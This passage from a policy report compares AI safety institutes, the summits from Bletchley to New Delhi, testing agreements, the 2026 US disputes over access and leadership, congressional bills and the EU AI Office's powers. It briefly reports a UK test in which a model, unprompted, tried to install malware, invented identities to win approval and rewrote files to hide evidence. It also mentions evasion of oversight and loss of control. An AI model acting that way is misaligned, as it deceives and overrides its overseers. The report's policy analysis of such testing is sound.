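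Canada's institute has a budget of C$10 million a year, about half that of the American center. Most of it pays for research, which suits a country with strong universities and few frontier developers. France joined its cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, the national measurement laboratory and a group that analyses online platforms, without spending anything on a new organisation. It gave a defence secretariat a leading role, which suggests a security remit, but the measurement laboratory also brings experience of testing ordinary products.

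### China's association

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented around the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry.

Several members test models or study extreme risks, so the association can speak with authority about Chinese research. It also gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, which seems to be its main purpose. But it can't commit the Chinese government to a policy or make a company hand over a model. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, has that power. It requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, and much of that assessment concerns political content.

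British or American officials can therefore compare methods with the association much as they would with a university, but an agreement to test Chinese models before release would need the backing of a ministry or the regulator.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The declaration signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is best known for its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, so governments with different concerns could accept it. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the European Union.

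At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders' declaration gave innovation and inclusivity equal rank with safety as goals. The summit also added a role for safety institutes in international cooperation, which over twenty countries endorsed (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). India joined the ministers' statement, but China did not sign it. The statement was the summit series' most specific text on catastrophic risk, because it named AI help with chemical and biological weapons and AI evasion of human oversight as severe risks for which governments should develop thresholds.

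The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called an "action" summit, and its statement dropped the warning of catastrophe and focused instead on poorer countries' access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. About sixty countries and organisations signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government objected that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security, and three days later it renamed its AI safety institute.

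India hosted the "impact" summit in New Delhi from February 16 to 21, 2026 (Vikaspedia, *IndiaAI Mission Strengthens AI Driven Governance through Collaboration and Innovation*). Its declaration was mostly about spreading AI's benefits through skills, access to computing and economic growth. Secure and trustworthy AI was one of seven themes, and the commitments were voluntary. More than eighty countries and organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China.

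Broad support is thus a poor measure of agreement about risk. China did not endorse the text with the most precise account of severe harm, while nearly everyone endorsed the New Delhi text because it required very little on safety.

### What the Network can agree on

The institutes' own network has a narrower membership and a more technical role. Ten members founded it in San Francisco on November 21, 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India and China are not members.

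In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members called themselves technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety", but they didn't specify which risks they meant and mentioned neither bias nor biological weapons. They said they would act "in line with our mandates", and they qualified each of the four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The founders had therefore left the dispute over scope to national governments before anyone changed the name.

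That change came at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), attributed the new focus to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The new name dropped "safety", and inclusion was no longer a stated priority, though the announcement did refer to sharing AI's benefits. Trust became prominent, chiefly as a condition for people to adopt AI. Members with a security remit could accept this as easily as those with a broad one.

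The Network has produced useful work on these terms. In June 2025, its members published a joint test of two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. This is the kind of evidence needed to support India's argument, although India hasn't joined the Network.

The first guidance document followed in the summer of 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises independent evaluators to define the purpose of a test before choosing benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, keep proper logs, and work repeatedly on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The members plan to turn to AI agents next.

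Better measurement helps under any remit, since a sloppy test of bias is as misleading as a sloppy test of cyber skills. It can also settle some factual disputes. For example, if evaluators find that a model gives a novice no real help with a pathogen, ministers have less reason to spend money on that danger. But measurement can't determine whether a small chance of a pandemic matters more than thousands of unfair job rejections. The Network avoids that question, and probably has to if its members are to keep working together.

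Evaluators face the same question when they plan a test. In a paper for the Network, France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform, and for whom. Elicitation suits tests for dangerous capabilities, where the worry is what a determined attacker could get out of a model, but someone checking a recruitment tool needs to know how it behaves in ordinary use. Singapore's paper argues for realistic tests of whole systems, which would be better for that kind of check.

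How much an institute should publish also depends on the risks it tests for. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they work, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. Under that rule, an institute that mostly tests for bias could publish nearly everything, while one that mostly tests for biological weapons would have to keep much of its evidence secret.

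## Securing access, legal standing and independence

An institute can carry out its remit, broad or narrow, only if it has access to the models and nobody can silence it. Its independence depends on who grants that access, who can dismiss its head, who decides what it publishes and who funds it. These arrangements differ among the UK institute, the US center and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models.

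| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | Companies, by agreement | Companies, by agreement | EU law, for models on the EU market |
| Who can dismiss the head? | The government | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House | The European Commission |
| Who decides on publication? | The institute, though ministers could stop it | White House officials paused its reports in June 2026 | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
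| Who pays? | The UK government | Congress, plus a government loan | The EU budget |

Public money funds all three institutes, so none of them depends on fees from the companies it tests. The problems in 2026 came from the other three questions.

### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the American institute in 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer.

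The second gap narrowed on May 5, 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests.

The government had also renegotiated the older agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, so the change of remit affected the terms of access. A Commerce Department spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, Transformer reports, the department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

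OpenAI has publicly backed the center and in early June called for the government to strengthen it. But developers can have their own reasons for wanting a strong federal tester. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a June draft House bill that would have established the center in law and overridden many state AI laws.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

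On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

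A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy did not stop the British testers from finding vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6 and Mythos.

Anthropic seems to have complied. It made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to some American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible". By Kelly's count, this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model to the UK institute. OpenAI declined to comment.

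The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of October 11 that American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer, at least for Anthropic, which had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story.

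The UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding the model's export. The US Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that same summer. A country that tests other countries' models therefore needs the consent of both the companies and a foreign government.

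How much an institute loses in such a dispute depends on its remit. Researchers can still study persuasion or bias once a model is public, but an institute that tested only whether models help people make biological weapons could have done little work on the new models during those 17 days.

### The White House and the US center

The US center's difficulties came from its own government. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but he was out of the job after four days.

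Accounts differ on why Burns was replaced. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised he had worked for Anthropic, and Transformer also attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company. The Commerce Department said Burns was still going through onboarding when it picked someone else (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). On either account, the administration could replace the head within days without having to show that anything was wrong with his work.

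The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Raman was the third head in about three months.

Officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, then told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center kept testing models internally, and its findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3, which it assessed with the UK institute in July, did become public.

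Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The process also sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

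A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

The text does not name the center. It puts finance, defence and homeland security agencies in charge and gives NIST's director a consulting role. The threshold depends only on cyber capability, which is narrower than the center's own security remit. A model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a pathogen or for trying to escape its operators' control.

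The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework applies only to closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, according to *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026). It excludes open models, even though the UK institute has found that recent ones are only months behind closed ones in cyber capability.

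Some of the secrecy is justified. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Businesses that rely on a model may learn nothing about its score, even if the company that made it does.

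Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made a more commercial objection in a letter of June 26 to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. He argued that published findings help other researchers and had alerted American businesses to security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the center to work alongside the agency and to publish its own research "to the extent possible". Canada's institute proposed a similar rule, under which evaluators withhold only what would help an attacker.

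The UK institute, by contrast, publicly described an August 2026 test, Eastern Eye reported. In that test, a model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to win people's approval and rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without being told to.

### Staff from companies and intelligence agencies

Few people outside the AI companies know how to test a frontier model well, so the institutes hire from those companies. Paul Christiano, the US center's head of AI safety, previously led alignment work at OpenAI. The UK institute also draws on the intelligence services. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

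People from AI companies know how developers train models and where safeguards tend to fail. But they may own shares in a former employer or hope to go back, especially since the British institute pays less than the private sector. People from intelligence agencies understand weapons and hostile states, but those agencies keep most things secret and sometimes prefer to exploit a software flaw rather than have it fixed.

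Refusing to hire people who have worked at AI companies would leave an institute without competent testers. It makes more sense to require staff to sell their shares, to keep them off evaluations of a recent employer's models and to publish the rules. The Burns case shows why the rules should apply to everyone. If Burns lost the job for having worked at Anthropic, the White House applied an inconsistent standard, because Christiano's past at OpenAI was no obstacle. Such rules protect an institute from company influence and make it harder for politicians to use someone's past as a pretext.

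### Putting the center into law

The executive branch created the US center, and no statute sets out its duties. South Korea's institute has a statutory footing. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, a promised AI bill would have made the UK institute an arm's-length body, which works at some distance from ministers. The institute is still part of a government department.

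Members of Congress have tried several times to write the center into law. Early in 2026, Senator Todd Young introduced a bill that would do so and have the center develop voluntary testing standards. In June a bipartisan group in the House released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire outside auditors certified by the center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft authorised $100 million for the center. Most Democrats thought the draft went too far in overriding state laws, so its backers began moving parts of it into separate bills.

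One of these, the AI Security and Innovation Act, passed the House Science Committee unanimously on June 25. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, somewhat more than the center has now, and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the sum "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. According to Transformer, a House rule limited the authorisation to $20 million. The committee's chairman, Babin, thought the figure should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed.

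None of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If this bill passes, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the center alone. But legal existence does not by itself protect a director from dismissal or a report from suppression, so Congress would have to write those protections into the law.

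By December the debate had moved on to much stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
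| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval for advanced models | Models must meet government standards |

The SAFE AI Act would change the center most. It could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally, the stage at which a loss of control over AI research would begin. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the draft has just one Republican sponsor.

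Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed a wider framework, though it has no bill text. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. A committee aide suggested that weapons-related tests might need national security experts, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators. The framework also addresses children's use of AI and the use of AI in "consequential decisions" about people. It therefore covers much of both the frontier-risk and trustworthiness remits, but divides the work among more than one body.

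### The Super Intelligence Force

Without waiting for Congress, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Five days later, the Force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

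The Great American AI Act would have put the center in charge of auditors like these. Instead the Force is setting the requirements, and the center keeps its old duties of testing, guidance and liaison with industry. It can advise, but others make the decisions. The export controls on Mythos and Fable cast doubt on how much its advice counts. The center appears to have tested the model only days before the government blocked it, and Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision.

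The Force has the same weakness as the center. Trump created it without an act of Congress, and a later president could dissolve it just as easily.

### What the EU AI Office can compel

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. The Office exercises the Commission's legal powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which passed the same year. Developers of all such models must document them, with some exceptions for open ones. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because the Act classes these models as posing "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate and attack-test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

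Systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole, as well as to public health and security. This makes the Office's remit wider than those of the UK institute and the US center, though the harm must stem from a model's advanced capabilities and be able to spread at scale.

The Office normally starts by asking a developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. The Commission can then order changes, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

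The developers' duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

With these powers, the Office does not need a company's goodwill and can act on what it finds. OpenAI promptly fixed the flaws that the American team found in ChatGPT Agent, but it would have faced no consequences if it had not.

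A company is likely to be less candid with a regulator that can fine it than OpenAI was with the UK institute. The Act gives the Office no general right to test every model before release, and a developer that dislikes the rules can launch late in Europe or not at all. Member states remain responsible for national security, so the Office has less of the classified knowledge needed to test models for weapons risks.

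The EU's AI Office is not independent of politicians either, because it is part of the Commission, which chooses its head and also wants Europe's AI industry to grow. The law does protect the Office's duties, since only the EU's legislature can change the AI Act, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

In South Korea, the institute does the testing and a ministry handles enforcement. This may help developers speak more openly with the institute, as long as they believe it won't pass everything on to the ministry.
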